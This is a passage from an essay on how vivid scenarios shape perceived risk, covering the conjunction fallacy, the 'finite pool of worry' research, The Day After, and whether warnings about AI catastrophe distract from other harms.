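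A detailed scenario can make a danger easier to imagine but also distort people's estimates of how likely it is. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people that year. They asked others about an earthquake in California causing a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people. The average estimates were 2.2% for any such flood and 3.1% for the flood caused by the earthquake.

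This can't be right, because every Californian flood is a North American flood. In general, the probability that two things both happen can never be greater than the probability that either one happens:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Adding details to a story makes it more convincing but less likely. Suppose a scenario about AI has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones do. The whole scenario then has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A reader who finds each step likely may think the whole scenario is likely too.

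Describing a single extinction scenario in detail can make that scenario seem too likely to readers who believe it, and extinction seem too unlikely to readers who don't. A reader who finds a flaw in the scenario may decide that the danger has gone, although extinction could happen in many other ways. The total chance of extinction is at least as high as the chance of the most likely scenario, and could be much higher. Describing several scenarios briefly would reduce both errors, but would be less gripping.

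Fiske mentions evidence that imagining an event makes it seem more likely. In research by John Carroll in the 1970s, people who imagined a particular candidate winning an election expected him to do better. But *The Day After* didn't clearly have this effect. Fiske concludes that the film essentially didn't change how likely people thought nuclear war was, whereas Schofield and Pavelchak report that estimates changed. In one poll reported by *Time*, people even thought nuclear war less likely after watching. Perhaps viewers felt that leaders who had seen such a film would be more careful.

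### Does one worry drive out another?

Even an accurate scenario could do harm if it distracted people from other dangers. Elke Weber argues that people have a finite pool of worry, so when they worry more about one thing, they worry less about others. Her main evidence comes from an experiment with Argentine farmers, who rated their worry about politics, the weather and prices from 0 to 10. When the researchers gave them a forecast of bad weather for the coming season, their worry about the weather rose and their worry about politics fell, although nothing had changed in politics. Farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the weather (a correlation of about −0.5).

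However, the farmers may not have felt any calmer about politics. Someone who rated politics an 8 and then hears that a drought is coming may lower that rating to a 6 to show that the drought now matters more.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a much larger test, because it gave almost everyone a new worry at once. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen. People considered it a bigger threat than the virus. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) studied the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried about it more, they paid less attention to climate change but didn't worry about it less. The researchers,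 who included Weber herself, concluded that attention may be finite but that the evidence for a limit on worry is weak.

Other results are mixed. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, review studies which found that during the pandemic, concern about climate change fell slightly in Norway and rose in several other European countries. Recessions in Britain and the United States seem to have reduced concern. In their own survey of 2,014 Ukrainians in autumn 2023, 52% said the war had changed their lives completely, but about 49% were rather or very worried that they would personally experience bad weather linked to climate change within three years. We can't tell how many would have been worried in peacetime, but many people were clearly still able to worry about climate change during the war.

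A similar dispute exists about AI. In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) compare threats of extinction to endangered animals. People care a great deal about the Siberian tiger and very little about the sandy blind mole-rat. Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, is likewise a "charismatic" threat, they argue, and attracts worry that climate change deserves more. They distinguish intrinsic causes of worry, which are new evidence about the danger, from extrinsic ones, such as a good film. They suspect that part of the increase in worry about AI has extrinsic causes.

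The distinction is useful, but Agar and Vilaça offer no data, and their argument depends on the finite pool of worry. The passage they quote from Weber to support it is about attention, not worry. They also don't estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is, so they can't show that people worry about it too much. Some of the worry since they wrote has also had intrinsic causes, such as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

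The most direct evidence is against the view that warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments in which 10,800 people read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about those risks, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias, which already worried them much more.

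However, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people answering a survey can express concern about everything, while parliaments have limited time and foundations have limited money, so Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open whether talk of extinction affects funding and regulation. That fits Sisco and colleagues' finding. A gripping story about AI may not stop anyone from worrying about the climate, but it could still displace climate stories in the news.

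### Distress and manipulation

People who deliberately frighten others also have to consider the distress they cause. *The Day After* upset some viewers badly. One telephone operator took a call from a ten-year-old girl who seemed to be watching alone. Such distress might be worth causing if it prevented a war, but the studies found no change in what people wanted governments to do. People can at least choose whether to do private exercises, though those most likely to try them are probably already worried.

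Manipulation is harder to define. A film that makes people worry more without giving them new evidence works by an extrinsic cause, but Agar and Vilaça accept that it might still bring their worry closer to the right level. Even the name of a danger can change how much people fear it. In research Weber cites, reports of "mad cow disease" frightened people more than reports that used the disease's scientific name.

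A photograph of a flooded village can help someone understand a number they had already accepted, so not all of this is manipulation. A useful test is whether the method would work equally well for a danger that didn't exist. A skilled director could make an audience dread a black hole forming at the centre of the Earth, and in 1910 many people feared what would happen when the Earth passed through the tail of Halley's Comet. The visualization exercise has the same weakness, because you could picture your friends collapsing from an impossible virus just as vividly. People should therefore look at the evidence before they try to feel the danger, or they may start to mistake the feeling for evidence.

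Someone who frightens people also can't control how they respond. Two days before ABC showed *The Day After*, Reagan called it "anti-nuke" propaganda in his diary and wrote that "we're going to take it over". His Secretary of State, George Shultz, appeared on ABC right after the film and presented the horror of nuclear war as the reason for the government's existing policy.

### What would a well-calibrated response be?

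Forecasters call a person well calibrated if events that person considers 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Feelings about extinction can't be calibrated this way, because they don't grow in proportion to billions of deaths.

Realistically, a feeling about extinction can work like a smoke alarm, which makes someone go and look but is equally loud for burnt toast and a burning house. Getting a person to examine the evidence is most of what such a feeling can do. The person can then use arithmetic to help decide how much effort to make.

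Feelings are an especially unreliable guide to when we have done enough. Weber describes a "single action bias", in which people worried about a risk do one thing about it and then stop. American farmers concerned about global warming in the early 1990s tended to change how they farmed, change how they priced their crops, or lobby the government, but hardly ever did more than one of these. One action seems to have relieved their worry without removing the danger. Someone who signs a petition about AI and feels better may be in the same position.

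We can still judge whether people's feelings fit the facts. Somebody who is frightened by a 1% risk in an operation but feels nothing about a 5% risk of dying in a catastrophe should wonder whether they believe the 5% figure. People's alarm should also fall when the evidence improves, as it did for the asteroid 2024 YR4, and not just because newspapers have stopped covering the threat. Someone who mourns the lost future without being afraid of it may be responding to it quite accurately.

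We can't reasonably demand that the alarm last. The effect of *The Day After* on people's thoughts faded within weeks, but decisions made in those weeks could have lasted much longer. A woman who watches a frightening film about a pandemic might wait a few days, check how likely such a pandemic is, and set up a monthly donation to people who work on preventing one. The donations would continue even if her fear had faded by spring.
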